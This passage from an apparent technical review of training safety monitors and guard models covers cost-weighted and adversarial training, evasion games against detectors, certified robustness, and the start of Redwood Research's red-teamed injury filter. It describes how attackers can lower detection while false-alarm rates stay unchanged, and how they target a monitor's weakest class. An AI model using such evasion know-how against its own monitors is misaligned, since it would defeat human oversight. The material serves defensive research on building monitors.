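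If attackers can choose among several attacks, the limit on the miss rate has to hold for the attack that is missed most often. The monitor from the previous section has one check for attack A and another for the harder attack B. If A and B are equally common, keeping the average miss rate at 10% requires a false alarm rate of at least about 25%, and the settings that achieve this minimum miss 14% of B. Attackers who learn this will all use B. Keeping both miss rates at 10% requires a false alarm rate of about 28%, so in this example protecting against the switch adds only about 3 percentage points.

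The miss limit is not enough by itself. A detector that flags everything has FNR = 0 and satisfies any limit, and in the example every threshold below −0.09 satisfies the limit. The FPR term makes −0.09 better than −10. Without it, training lowers the threshold until the detector meets the limit, λ then falls to zero, and nothing raises the threshold again. A limit of exactly zero has the same effect even with the FPR term, because with two overlapping normal distributions only a detector that flags everything has no misses. La Malfa and colleagues, who require zero failures in their game, therefore choose the most helpful defender among those that never fail.

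### When moving the threshold is enough

Developers can sometimes train symmetrically and account for costs only at deployment, by moving the threshold. This works when training uses a proper loss, the data is fixed, and the model has enough capacity. A proper loss, such as log loss, is lowest on average when the model outputs the true probability of each label. Thresholding those probabilities gives the best detector for any cost ratio. The running example meets these conditions, since the same score is best at every cost ratio and only the threshold changes.

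Rewards based on hard decisions break the first condition. Suppose training rewards a guard model only for a correct "safe" or "unsafe" label. In the running example, with equal classes, a model that outputs 1% for every score below 1.5 and 99% for every score above it gets the same reward as one that reports true probabilities. Lowering its threshold from 50% to 2% changes none of its decisions, and lowering it to 1% flags everything. Inaccurate probabilities are a smaller problem if they still rank items correctly, as Elkan notes naive Bayes classifiers usually do even though their probabilities are too extreme. Ling and Sheng describe a method that needs only the ranking, because it tests candidate thresholds by cross-validation on the training data and picks the one with the lowest total cost.

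A model with limited capacity can't make every distinction well, and the best compromise can depend on the costs of misses and false alarms. Suppose a developer can train one of two models. Both give harmless items scores from N(0,1). Model A gives harmful items scores from N(3,1), and model B gives them scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5.

| | Best balanced accuracy | False alarms at a 0.1% miss rate |
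|---|---|---|
| Model A | 93.3% | 54% |
| Model B | 91.5% | 32% |

The ROC curves of models A and B cross, so neither is better at every operating point. Symmetric training that maximizes balanced accuracy selects A, while training for few misses from the start selects B. Lowering A's threshold afterward to get few misses produces far more false alarms than using B.

Bach and colleagues study this problem for linear classifiers. The usual way to draw a ROC curve is to train once and then move the classifier's threshold by shifting its intercept. They also retrain with different weights on misses and false alarms, which changes how the classifier combines its inputs. In their examples, using both adjustments gives a better curve than using only one. It can never give a worse curve, because it includes all the same classifiers.

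Training with the true costs as weights may not give the best classifier for those costs, because linear classifiers trained on a smooth substitute for the error count do not respond to weights exactly as the cost formula assumes. Bach and colleagues prove, for two such losses and data drawn from mixtures of normal distributions, that when the real costs are extremely unequal, the training weights should almost always be less unequal than the costs. In some cases, classifiers trained with extreme weights are worse than trivial ones that ignore the input. They propose training with many weights, shifting each classifier's threshold, and picking the best result at the real costs on held-out data. Their algorithm does this for support vector machines with about as much computation as training one. Developers of large guard models have no such algorithm and could try only a few weights.

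Fixed data is the condition most specific to adversarial training. An adversary that only needs to fool the current detector can stop once an item's score falls below the training threshold. In the running example, that threshold is 1.5, so the adversary might lower the scores of harmful items to 1.4 and stop. If the developer then moves the threshold to −0.09, the detector catches all of these attacks and its miss rate appears to be zero. But a real attacker who faces the new threshold will keep lowering the score until it is below −0.09, a range that the training attacks never reached.

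False alarms have the same problem. If Deng and colleagues' loop uses a threshold of 50%, a harmless rewrite that the model gives a 30% probability of harm counts as correct and stays out of the training data. If the model is then deployed with a threshold of 1%, that rewrite becomes a false alarm of a kind the model was never trained on. Developers can avoid much of this by choosing the deployment threshold before the search begins, or by rewarding the adversary for changing the score as much as possible. The second option requires an adversary strong enough to use the extra reward.

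### Changing the game

A developer also chooses which items the adversary may alter and how much to reward it for each kind of detector error. Let r_M be the adversary's reward for a miss and r_F its reward for a false alarm. With r_F = 0 instead of r_F = r_M, the game no longer pushes the two error rates toward each other.

The choice of which items the training adversary may alter can matter even when the detector weights both errors equally. Suppose real attackers can lower the scores of harmful items by 1 but cannot change the scores of harmless ones, and the two classes are equally common. In the running example, the harmful mean falls from 3 to 2, the best threshold is 1, and both error rates are 16%. If the training adversary can also raise the scores of harmless items by 1, training puts the threshold at 1.5. Against real attackers, the detector then flags 6.7% of harmless items and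 misses 31% of harmful ones, nearly double the miss rate at the best threshold.

However, an adversary that can alter only harmful items supplies no hard harmless examples. One compromise is to let it alter both classes and set r_M and r_F in proportion to the costs. Another is to collect hard harmless examples separately and keep them in a fixed part of the training set.

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, write a game with a fixed part like this:

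min over w of max over X in S(w) of F(w, X)

w stands for the detector's parameters and X for the adversary's data. F is the detector's loss on a fixed data set plus its loss on X. S(w) is the set of versions of X that best serve the adversary's objective while staying similar enough to the originals. If several versions serve it equally well, the adversary is assumed to choose the one that most increases the detector's loss. Because the adversary has its own objective, a developer can give it different payoffs from the detector's. The fixed data set keeps ordinary harmless items in the loss.

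The similarity limit prevents the adversary from fooling the detector with nonsense. Benfield and colleagues give the example of a spam email that reads "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it". Changing it to "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it." fools their detector and keeps the meaning, with a similarity of 0.992 to the original. A string of random letters fools the detector even better, giving the adversary a loss of 0.443 compared with 0.869 for the reworded email, but its similarity is only 0.735. An unrestricted adversary would choose the random letters, which no spammer would send. With a minimum similarity of 0.9, it has to choose something like the reworded email.

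Training on unrealistic attacks makes a detector too pessimistic about what harmful items can look like, and Benfield and colleagues report that the restricted game performs better on average than the unrestricted one. But the limit is hard to set. If it is too tight, the deployed detector will face attacks that the adversary was not allowed to try in training. Similar wording is also an imperfect measure of whether an attack is still harmful, since a jailbreak can look nothing like the original request and still get the same answer.

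### Neyman–Pearson games

*Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) combines a limit on the false-alarm rate with an attacker who responds to the detector. The attacker knows whether a user is normal or abnormal and can change the user's messages before they reach the detector. The detector maximizes its detection rate subject to the false-alarm limit. The attacker, who gains nothing from false alarms, minimizes the detection rate plus a penalty of κ times how far the altered messages depart from the original distribution.

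The best attack against a detector that does not account for the attacker leaves normal users' messages unchanged. For each abnormal message that the detector would flag, it multiplies the probability by e^(−1/κ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, the detector in the running example catches 91% of harmful items when there is no attack. The attack reduces this to 79% at κ = 1 and to under 7% at κ = 0.2. The false-alarm rate stays at exactly 5%, so an operator who monitored only that rate would not notice the attack.

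Hu and colleagues say that when a miss is more serious than a false alarm, the detector should limit misses rather than false alarms. This is harder to guarantee because the attacker controls the items that the limit covers. A threshold of −0.09 gives 0.1% misses without an attack but 13% at κ = 0.2. Keeping misses at 0.1% under that attack requires a threshold of about −1.35, which gives 91% false alarms. A miss limit therefore has to apply to the miss rate after the attacker has responded, which is why the constraint in adversarial training uses the worst case.

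Hu and colleagues also study a detector that accounts for how the attacker alters the distributions. At equilibrium, the attacker blends the two distributions over a range of messages to make them harder to tell apart. This detector does worse than one that faces no attacker, but better than one that doesn't account for the attack. In this version the limit applies to each message, which the detector flags only if the probability that the user is normal is below α. With α = 5%, it flags only above a 95% probability of harm, which by the cost rule is as if one false alarm were as bad as 19 misses. Safety monitors usually need to treat misses as worse than false alarms.

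Their test uses 25,193 records of network connections, 47% of them intrusions. The only feature is whether a login failed, which happened in about 97% of the intrusions and 29% of the normal connections. The informed detector had a better ROC curve than the unaware one. The test illustrates the theory, but one yes-or-no feature is much simpler than the text and actions that an AI monitor reads.

Barni and Tondi (2013), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, study a detector that can collect unlimited evidence. The detector sees a long sequence of symbols and uses only the frequency of each symbol to decide whether the sequence came from a normal source. It knows that source only from training sequences, and it must keep the false-alarm probability below a limit. The attacker alters a sequence from a different source, within a distortion limit, so that the detector will accept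 it as normal.

Barni and Tondi show that as the sequences get longer, the game has only one pair of strategies that rational players would choose. They also define an indistinguishability region, the set of sources for which the miss probability does not approach zero as the sequence grows. For example, suppose the normal source produces 50% ones, another source produces 55%, and the attacker may change a tenth of the symbols. The attacker can match the normal frequency, and a longer sequence does not help the detector. A source that produces 80% ones remains detectable, because the attacker can lower the share only to about 70%.

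The attacker does better in this game than in one where both sides know the normal source exactly. The region is the same whether the two sides share a training sequence or have independent ones, so keeping the detector's training data secret does not shrink it. Neither cost weights nor a miss limit can help inside the region, so a developer has to give the detector more informative features or make it harder to alter items without losing their harmful effect.

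### Errors over a long conversation

An attacker who talks to a model can try many times, so a miss rate per message understates the risk of a conversation. La Malfa and colleagues (2026) prove separate bounds for the two errors. Their monitor reads the conversation so far at each of N turns and marks it safe or risky to answer, and the model refuses whenever the mark is "risky". Let δ_FN be the highest probability that the monitor marks an unsafe conversation safe, and δ_FP the highest probability that it marks as risky one where a useful answer is needed. Then

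- the probability of a harmful outcome is at most N·δ_FN
- the model keeps at least a share 1 − δ_FP of the helpfulness it would have with a perfect monitor.

The safety bound holds because a harmful outcome requires at least one turn where the monitor marks an unsafe conversation safe. Each turn has at most a δ_FN chance of this, and adding the chances over N turns gives the bound. The safety bound assumes that refusing every request is always safe. The helpfulness bound assumes that total helpfulness is the sum of each turn's contribution, so a false alarm loses only the value of its own turn.

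In the running example, suppose the scores vary because of fresh random noise at every turn. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 10 turns requires a miss rate of 0.1% per turn. The false-alarm rate is then 54%, and the model is guaranteed to keep only 46% of its helpfulness. Over 100 turns, the required miss rate is 0.01% per turn, and the guaranteed share of helpfulness is 24%.

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that in long interactions, avoiding misses is especially important even if it means more refusals. That conclusion depends on how false alarms add up. If the operator ends a conversation at the first flag, an attacker gets no second try after being caught, so the risk is at most δ_FN however long the conversation is. But the longer a harmless conversation runs, the more likely a false alarm is to end it. With an independent 5% false-alarm rate at each turn, only 36% of harmless 20-turn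 conversations reach the end. False alarms add up the same way in a long task that a single wrong refusal would ruin.

The theorem's error rates are also much stricter than ordinary test error rates, because each is the worst case over all conversations, with the probability taken only over the monitor's own randomness. A deterministic monitor that misses even one unsafe conversation therefore has δ_FN = 1, which makes the safety bound useless. La Malfa and colleagues construct a monitor whose average error is as small as desired but which fails every time against an attacker who knows which conversations it gets wrong.

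Guaranteeing few misses without finding these weak points can require a great many false alarms. In another of their theorems, an unknown combination of known fragments is harmful, and the monitor has to learn which one from a limited number of labeled conversations. Suppose there are 50 fragments, the harmful combination has three of them, and each conversation contains at most 10. One conversation can then test at most 120 of the 19,600 possible combinations. A monitor that has learned from 10 conversations and must flag the harmful combination with 95% probability, whichever it is, will on average flag at least 82% of all combinations by mistake. With 80 conversations, the theorem's lower bound on false alarms falls to zero. An adversary that finds real misses can also reduce false alarms, because the monitor no longer has to flag everything that might be harmful.

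## Experiments on image classifiers with weighted or equalized classes

Giving misses 100 times the weight of false alarms in the training loss should make a detector flag more readily. In large neural networks the effect can disappear, because a network that classifies every training example correctly has no misses to reduce by accepting more false alarms. Most controlled tests of this problem, and of adversarial training with unequally weighted errors, use image classifiers because researchers can train many copies that differ only in how training handles each class. This is much harder with a deployed monitor.

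### Cost weights that fade

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. They reduced the weight of one class's loss, so the ratio of the two classes' weights ranged from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, networks that gave dogs more weight labeled more test images as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the share of images labeled as dogs no longer varied with the weights.

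On average, 82% of the 17 networks trained with different class weights gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that had the same class weights but different random starting points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because each of the 17 labels came from a majority vote over nine runs, which removes some random disagreement. Still, changing the class weights seems to have affected the labels no more than random variation did.

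Byrd and Lipton flipped the labels of 5% of the training images, so that no general rule could predict every label. The networks memorized the wrong labels too, and weighting the classes again had little effect. Harmful and harmless requests also overlap, and a large guard model could memorize its training set in the same way.

Removing examples had a lasting effect, unlike weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the networks labeled more images as the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo the shift. In Elkan's theory, changing the number of examples is interchangeable with changing their weights, but this did not hold for these networks.

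In their one test on text, Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. The effect of the weights faded there too, but the most heavily weighted models took more than 100 epochs to settle, and developers usually train BERT on a new task for three or four. Class weights would probably still affect a guard model trained that briefly.

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat-and-dog experiment with weights from 128:1 to 1:128. By about epoch 230, every network labeled roughly half of the test images as dogs, which is the correct share. Vo used the same images and a nearly identical network, with three runs per setting, so the experiment checks the original result but provides little evidence about other kinds of data.

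### Why the boundary stops responding

A detector with a single input x shows the mechanism. Suppose its score is s·(x − b), so that b is the boundary between harmless and harmful, and s measures how confident the detector is on either side. The nearest harmless training example is at 0 and the nearest harmful one is at 1. For examples well inside the correct side, log loss is close to an exponential, so with a weight of w on misses the total loss is about

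w·e^(−s(1−b)) + e^(−sb)

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = ½ − ln(w)/(2s)

With a weight of w = 100, the boundary is at 0.27 when s = 10, at 0.48 when s = 100 and at 0.498 when s = 1,000. Once the detector separates the examples, training can always lower the loss further by increasing s, so the boundary moves toward ½ whatever the weight. The boundary at ½ is the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest example on either side.

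Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove a general version. For a linear classifier on data it can separate, any bounded set of importance weights eventually leads to the maximum-margin boundary. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so halving the distance can require squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. This fits the slow fading in the experiments. Under stricter assumptions, including no bias terms, they also prove that a neural network's margin tends to the same maximum whatever the importance weights.

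The weights permanently affect a classifier that can't separate the data. One of Vo's experiments uses points in two interlocking crescents, which a straight line can't separate. After 10,000 epochs, the boundary of a logistic regression still depended on the weights, while a small neural network separated the crescents perfectly with every weighting tested.

L2 regularization can restore some of the weights' effect because it penalizes large parameters, which stops s from growing. If s stays at 10 in the example, a weight of 100 keeps the boundary at 0.27. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization did preserve some of the weights' influence. Batch normalization, which rescales the outputs of a network's layers, also preserved some, though they could not determine why. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training but doesn't penalize large parameters, did not.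 In Vo's replication, L2 regularization helped only when the training set had equal numbers of cats and dogs.

Stopping early works for the same reason, since s has not had time to grow. But the effective cost ratio then depends on the stopping time or the size of the penalty as well as on w. If s is 20 instead of 10, a weight of 100 moves the boundary half as far. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose a penalty that gives the intended weighting, and none of these experiments yields a formula for it. A developer who trains with a weight of 100 should therefore measure the error rates on held-out data and set the threshold from those, without assuming that a miss counts 100 times as much as a false alarm in the trained detector.

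### Moving the training examples

The maximum-margin boundary depends on where the training examples are, so moving the examples moves the boundary permanently. If the harmful example in the one-input detector shifts from 1 to 0.6, the final boundary shifts from 0.5 to 0.3, regardless of the weights. Adversarial training can provide these shifted examples.

Chen, Al Kontar and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, first confirmed that weighting failed. They took a network with 100% training accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and kept training it with a loss that penalized only one kind of mistake, such as reading a 4 as a 9. They repeated this for all 90 ordered pairs of digits, and the penalized error did not improve.

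They then altered the training images instead. For each costly confusion, their method takes an image of the true class and changes it, by no more than a set amount, to make the costly wrong answer as likely as possible. It stops changing the image once the network gives that answer, then trains the network to label the altered image correctly. Costlier confusions get more of this training. In a toy problem with three classes, where only one confusion between two of them had a cost, the boundary between those two classes moved and the others hardly changed.

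On CIFAR-10, with randomly drawn costs, a few of them very large, the average cost per test image fell by 23%, from 5.49 to 4.20 on the paper's scale, while accuracy barely changed, from 95.70% to 95.54%. A rival method that penalizes costly errors in the loss reached a cost of 5.07, and another that trains the network to predict costs reached 5.12. On MNIST, the cost fell from 0.46 to 0.25, and accuracy from 99.67% to 99.62%. Giving the altered images too much influence made the results worse, and at the highest settings the cost exceeded the original network's.

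These tests had no attacker because Chen and colleagues only wanted to reduce serious mistakes on ordinary images. The cost-sensitive training on CIFAR-10 lasted only 10 epochs, so some of the gain may come from weights that had not yet faded. They also prove that with two classes, making the wrong answer as likely as possible is the same as maximizing the log loss. For a monitor with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels, their method therefore becomes ordinary adversarial training with cost weights on the altered examples.

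### Robustness that depends on the cost

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, brought costs into training that gives a guarantee against attack. They start from a cost matrix, a table whose entry C_jk is the harm done when an attacker makes an image of class j look like class k. An entry of zero means that nobody minds. Their training objective is

average log loss on unaltered images + α·Σ_j (1/N_j)·Σ_(i in class j) log(1 + Σ_k C_jk·e^(−J_i(j,k)))

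N_j is the number of training images in class j. J_i(j,k) is a lower bound on the score of the true class j minus the score of class k, under every allowed change to image i. When J is large and positive, the attack cannot succeed and the term is close to zero. When J is negative, the term grows, and it grows faster for more serious confusions. The constant α sets the weight of the guarantee relative to accuracy on unaltered images.

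The baseline was a network trained to resist all confusions equally. In the table, "uncertified" is the share of images in the costly classes for which the method can't rule out a costly confusion. This is an upper limit on the share that can be attacked successfully, because some uncertified images may still be safe.

| Costly confusion | Uncertified, baseline | Uncertified, cost-sensitive | Ordinary error, baseline | Ordinary error, cost-sensitive |
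|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 read as 9 | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| 8 read as anything else | 22.3% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Any even digit misread | 13.1% | 9.4% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| Frog taken for a bird | 19.9% | 1.2% | 31.8% | 27.9% |
| Dog taken for anything else | 57.2% | 28.9% | 31.8% | 30.7% |

The gains are largest when the cost matrix penalizes only one confusion and smallest when it penalizes half of them. Ordinary accuracy did not suffer in these tasks, and often improved, because the network no longer had to resist attacks that cause unpenalized confusions. The network gets no training against those attacks, so it has no protection if one of the unpenalized confusions later turns out to matter.

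A two-label monitor has far fewer kinds of error to trade off, because its cost matrix has only two off-diagonal entries, one for misses and one for false alarms. It can therefore gain robustness against misses only by losing robustness against false alarms. Zhang and Evans also found that ordinary cost-sensitive classifiers, trained without any defense against attack, were ineffective against adversaries.

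### A certified radius for costly mistakes

The guarantees of Zhang and Evans work only for small networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, use a method that scales better. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the correct answer wins by a wide enough margin, no small change to the image can overturn it. The size of change that the guarantee covers is the certified radius,

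r = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the share of noisy copies that get the correct answer, p_B is the share that get the most common wrong answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. Xin and colleagues let p_B be the share that get the most common *costly* wrong answer. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the classifier assigns 60% of an image's noisy copies to the correct class, 35% to a harmless wrong class and 5% to a costly one. The standard radius is then 0.16, and the radius against costly mistakes is 0.47.

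With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the two radii are equal. The new certificate therefore gives a two-label monitor nothing by itself, and any improvement has to come from training. Xin and colleagues' training method, Margin-CS, adds a penalty for correctly classified images whose radius is too small, with separate targets for costly and ordinary classes. They compared it with existing methods and with versions of those methods that simply give the costly class more weight. These are the results on CIFAR-10 when one class is costly to misclassify:

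| Training method | Accuracy | Costly class certified at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Gaussian noise, reweighted | 64.2% | 50.6% |
| SmoothAdv (noise and adversarial examples) | 66.9% | 27.1% |
| SmoothAdv, reweighted | 66.1% | 53.5% |
| Margin-CS | 67.5% | 54.8% |

Plain reweighting produced most of the gain here, even though it had no effect in Byrd and Lipton's fully trained networks. The difference is probably due to the noise, which leaves these networks wrong on about a third of images, so reweighting can still shift many mistakes from one class to another. Adversarial training of a monitor may likewise make cost weights more effective, as long as the adversary keeps finding examples that the monitor can't fit.

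Margin-CS has a clearer advantage in two other comparisons. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, it certified 81.1% of the costly class at 79.6% accuracy, while reweighted Gaussian training certified 73.3% at 74.6% accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a single costly pair, Margin-CS and an older method by Zhang and Evans both certified about 93%, but accuracy was 80.9% for Margin-CS and 61.2% for the older method.

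The most realistic test used HAM10k, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. Xin and colleagues gave calling a malignant lesion benign 10 times the weight of the reverse error. Margin-CS still missed most malignant lesions, but it detected 41.3% of them, compared with 25.0% for the best method that ignored the weighting. Accuracy was about 83% for both.

At a cost ratio of 10, Margin-CS does worse than calling every lesion malignant. The reported accuracy, detection rate and precision (52% of flagged lesions were malignant) imply that about 17% of the lesions were malignant and that the false-alarm rate was about 8%. Margin-CS therefore costs about 1.08 per lesion, compared with 0.83 for calling every lesion malignant. Training with unequal costs did not make up for leaving the threshold unchanged. The smoothed classifier outputs the class that wins the vote, so with two classes its threshold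 is 50%, whereas the cost rule would flag any lesion with at least a 9% chance of being malignant.

### Protecting only the class that attackers want to escape

Spammers want their messages to pass as ordinary mail, but nobody disguises ordinary mail as spam. Older defenses used this fact. Some malware detectors, for example, have scores that can only rise when a file gains features, so an attacker can't escape detection by adding innocent-looking content. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to attackers who can change any part of the input by a limited amount.

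Their network computes a score g and flags an item when g is above zero. They restrict the network's weights so that g is convex, which means that its graph bends upward and never falls below any of its tangents. One tangent therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for the score everywhere. The certified radius for a flagged item x is the distance at which the tangent could reach zero:

r(x) = g(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ)·‖∇g(φ(x))‖)

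The feature map φ is a fixed transformation of the input that allows the network to have more complicated boundaries, and Lip(φ) is the largest factor by which φ can stretch a distance. The last term is the steepness of g, in a norm that matches how the developer measures changes to the input.

Suppose the score is g(x) = x² − 1, with no feature map. At x = 3 the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the item stays flagged under any change smaller than 8/6, or about 1.33. The true distance to the boundary is 2, so the certificate is valid but conservative. At x = 0 the score is −1 and the item passes as harmless. To certify that it will keep passing, the developer would need an upper bound on the score, but a tangent to a convex function gives only a lower bound. Only a straight line has tangents that give both. Protecting one class is therefore easier than protecting both, because the developer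 can use a much richer set of functions.

The drawback is a restriction on which inputs the network can classify as harmless. Without a feature map, the set of those inputs must be convex, with no dents or holes. Pfrommer and colleagues show that this is less restrictive than it sounds for images, which have thousands of dimensions. No cat image in the CIFAR-10 training set is a weighted average of the dog images, or vice versa, so some convex network could separate them perfectly. In practice, their network without a feature map reached only 73.4% training accuracy.

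They tested the approach on images of two handwritten digits, two kinds of shirt, and cats and dogs, and on malware files encoded as images. When they measured a change to an image by the sum of its pixel changes, the certified radii were at least as large as those of the best rival methods. By other measures, the radii were comparable but not the best. On the malware files, the radii were about a hundred times as large as those from randomized smoothing, and each took 0.003 seconds to compute, compared with nearly two minutes for randomized smoothing.

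In the malware test, each pixel is one byte, so a radius of r means that an attacker can't evade detection by rewriting any r bytes. Pfrommer and colleagues warn that this is mainly an illustration, because reordering unrelated instructions can change a great many bytes without changing the program's behavior.

The comparisons also set each classifier's threshold so that accuracy was the same on both classes. This is a fair way to compare methods, but an operator worried about misses would choose a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold enlarges the certified radius of every flagged item. At the extreme, the network flags every item, including all the harmless ones, and every radius is infinite. A large radius on the harmful class therefore means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

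### Attacks that raise the expected cost

Attacks can also target the costs that a classifier takes into account. In *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019) divided the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection into 900 ordinary and 100 sensitive ones. Mistaking a sensitive image for an ordinary one had a cost of 200, the reverse had a cost of 5, and confusing classes within a group had a cost of 1 or 2. They took a classifier that had already been adversarially trained and had it predict either the most likely class or the class with the lowest expected cost.

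The new attack alters an image so that even the best available prediction has a high expected cost. For a two-label monitor, it pushes the probability of harm toward the flagging threshold, where passing and flagging have the same expected cost.

| Images | Most likely class: accuracy | Average cost | Lowest expected cost: accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 68.3% | 6.47 | 61.2% | 2.38 |
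| Attack aimed at costly wrong classes | 56.9% | 8.45 | 41.0% | 2.98 |
| Attack on expected cost | 60.1% | 13.94 | 49.2% | 3.50 |

The attack on expected cost raised cost more than the other attack did but caused fewer errors, so it would have seemed milder if judged by accuracy alone.

Cost-sensitive prediction was still a much better defense than predicting the most likely class. Its average cost was 3.50 under attack, compared with 6.47 for most-likely-class prediction without an attack. A classifier that gave the same sensitive answer for every image would fall between the two, at about 4.7. When the attacker used more accurate probabilities, the cost of cost-sensitive prediction rose to 4.16, still below that of the constant answer. It fell to 3.39 if the defender corrected its probabilities too.

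These attacks used only 10 steps of search per image, and longer searches were considerably stronger. But the attacker knew the whole cost matrix, which an outsider usually wouldn't. Hartnett and colleagues chose the costs themselves and note that different costs might favor different strategies.

### The case for making every class equally robust

Research on robust fairness has the opposite aim of evening out errors across classes. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* that a standard adversarially trained network kept 71.9% accuracy on ships under attack but only 21.2% on cats, even though the training set had equal numbers of both.

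Cats did badly because they look like dogs, deer and other animals in the set, not because mistakes about cats matter less. Ordinary adversarial training minimizes the average loss, so it sacrifices accuracy on the hardest class, regardless of how much errors on that class matter. An attacker who can choose a target will choose the weak class. The developer of a general-purpose model may also not know which errors will be most harmful, since other people will decide how to use it. In that case, improving accuracy on the worst class is a sensible precaution, while a cost matrix based on guesses could leave an important class vulnerable.

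Zhi and colleagues' method, CODAT, lets an imagined adversary shift weight toward the classes with the highest loss, within a limit η on how far the weights may move from equal. The best response has a simple formula, which turns the training objective into

average class loss + √(η × variance of the class losses)

Suppose two classes have losses of 0.3 and 0.8. With η = 0.25, the adversary puts 75% of the weight on the worse class, and the objective is 0.675, compared with an average of 0.55. With η = 0, the method is ordinary adversarial training. With η = 1, all the weight goes to the worse class, which is the minimax rule. With ten classes, the minimax rule requires η = 9. Zhi and colleagues typically use values below 1, so they even out the classes only partly.

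On CIFAR-10 they tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks:

| Training method | Average, no attack | Average, attacked | Worst class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.8% | 47.0% | 18.8% |
| TRADES (separate terms for accuracy and robustness) | 82.4% | 49.5% | 24.5% |
| WAT (extra weight on the worst class) | 80.1% | 46.8% | 30.9% |
| CODAT | 80.6% | 46.6% | 32.3% |

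Compared with standard adversarial training, CODAT raised the worst class's accuracy under attack by 13.5 points and lowered the average across classes by only 0.4. The class that had been worst gained at least 13.5 points, so the other nine must have lost about 2 points each on average. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, by 3.2 points.

Some of the imbalance could be avoided without that sacrifice. TRADES has no fairness term, yet under attack it beat standard training on both the worst class and the average. Compared with TRADES, CODAT gains 7.8 points on the worst class but loses 3 points on the average under attack, a noticeably less attractive trade-off.

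The benefits were smaller on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Accuracy on the worst class under AutoAttack rose from 1% to 2%, a difference of one image, since each class has 100 test images.

For a monitor, the argument for fairness between classes is strong when the classes are different kinds of harm. If a guard model catches most requests about weapons but few about fraud, fraudsters benefit, and the average catch rate doesn't show the gap. The argument is much weaker between harmful and harmless items, because attackers rarely try to cause false alarms and operators usually know that a miss is worse, even if they can't say by how much. CODAT responds only to loss, so if harmless questions about sensitive subjects were the hardest class, it would shift training toward avoiding false alarms. A developer could instead equalize the miss rates across kinds of harm and choose the false-alarm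 rate separately, or multiply each class's loss by the cost of its errors before equalizing, as the minimax rule with unequal costs does. Zhi and colleagues did not test either option.

### From small image changes to text

The image experiments are most informative about training. The argument that the effect of weights fades depends on the loss function and on whether the model can fit its data, so it isn't specific to images. The BERT test supports applying the argument to language models, at least for a task with two labels. High accuracy can also be misleading for any classifier, because a few errors of the more harmful kind can do a lot of damage.

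The certificates do not carry over to text in the same way. Changing each pixel by up to 2/255, the limit in Zhang and Evans's CIFAR-10 tests, leaves a frog looking like a frog, so the correct label stays the same. A person attacking a guard model can translate a request, spread it over several messages or invent a story around it. No radius around the original text covers all of these rewrites, and a radius large enough to cover many of them would also include harmless requests. Zhang and Evans describe a large gap between the attackers they can certify against and the unconstrained ones that may matter in practice. Hartnett and colleagues suggest text analysis as an application but tested only images.

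Most of these experiments also used equal or nearly equal classes, whereas harmful items are often rare in real traffic. The test sets are too small to measure very low miss rates. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the 1.2% of frogs that Zhang and Evans could not certify are 12 images. A true miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would usually produce no misses in a test of that size.

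## Experiments on detectors built to avoid misses

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at the AI safety group Redwood Research tried to build a text filter that would almost never miss a sentence of fiction in which someone gets hurt, which they used as a mild stand-in for a catastrophe. The filter came close to this goal on ordinary text, mostly because of where they set its threshold. Adversarial training had a different and smaller effect.

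### Redwood's injury filter

A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. A classifier scored the proposal, and if the score was too high, the system discarded it and drew another, up to 100 times. The classifier had to reject any sentence that introduced an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or that made an earlier injury worse than the reader would have expected. Illness and death counted as injuries. Human contractors labeled the data because no program could reliably tell whether a sentence implied an injury.

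The first classifier learned from 166,210 labeled passages, about 10% of them injurious. Several training choices favored catching injuries. Ziegler and colleagues counted every passage labeled "Unsure" as injurious. They repeated injurious examples up to five times to bring the two classes closer to balance. They also trained each classifier 25 times with different settings and kept the version with the fewest misses at a given amount of filtering. All four classifiers in the experiment used the same rule for "Unsure" labels, so its separate effect is unknown.

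Three rounds of attacks followed:

- Contractors wrote passages by hand while watching the classifier's score, and could submit one if they thought it contained an injury and it scored below 0.05. This gave 1,492 training passages.
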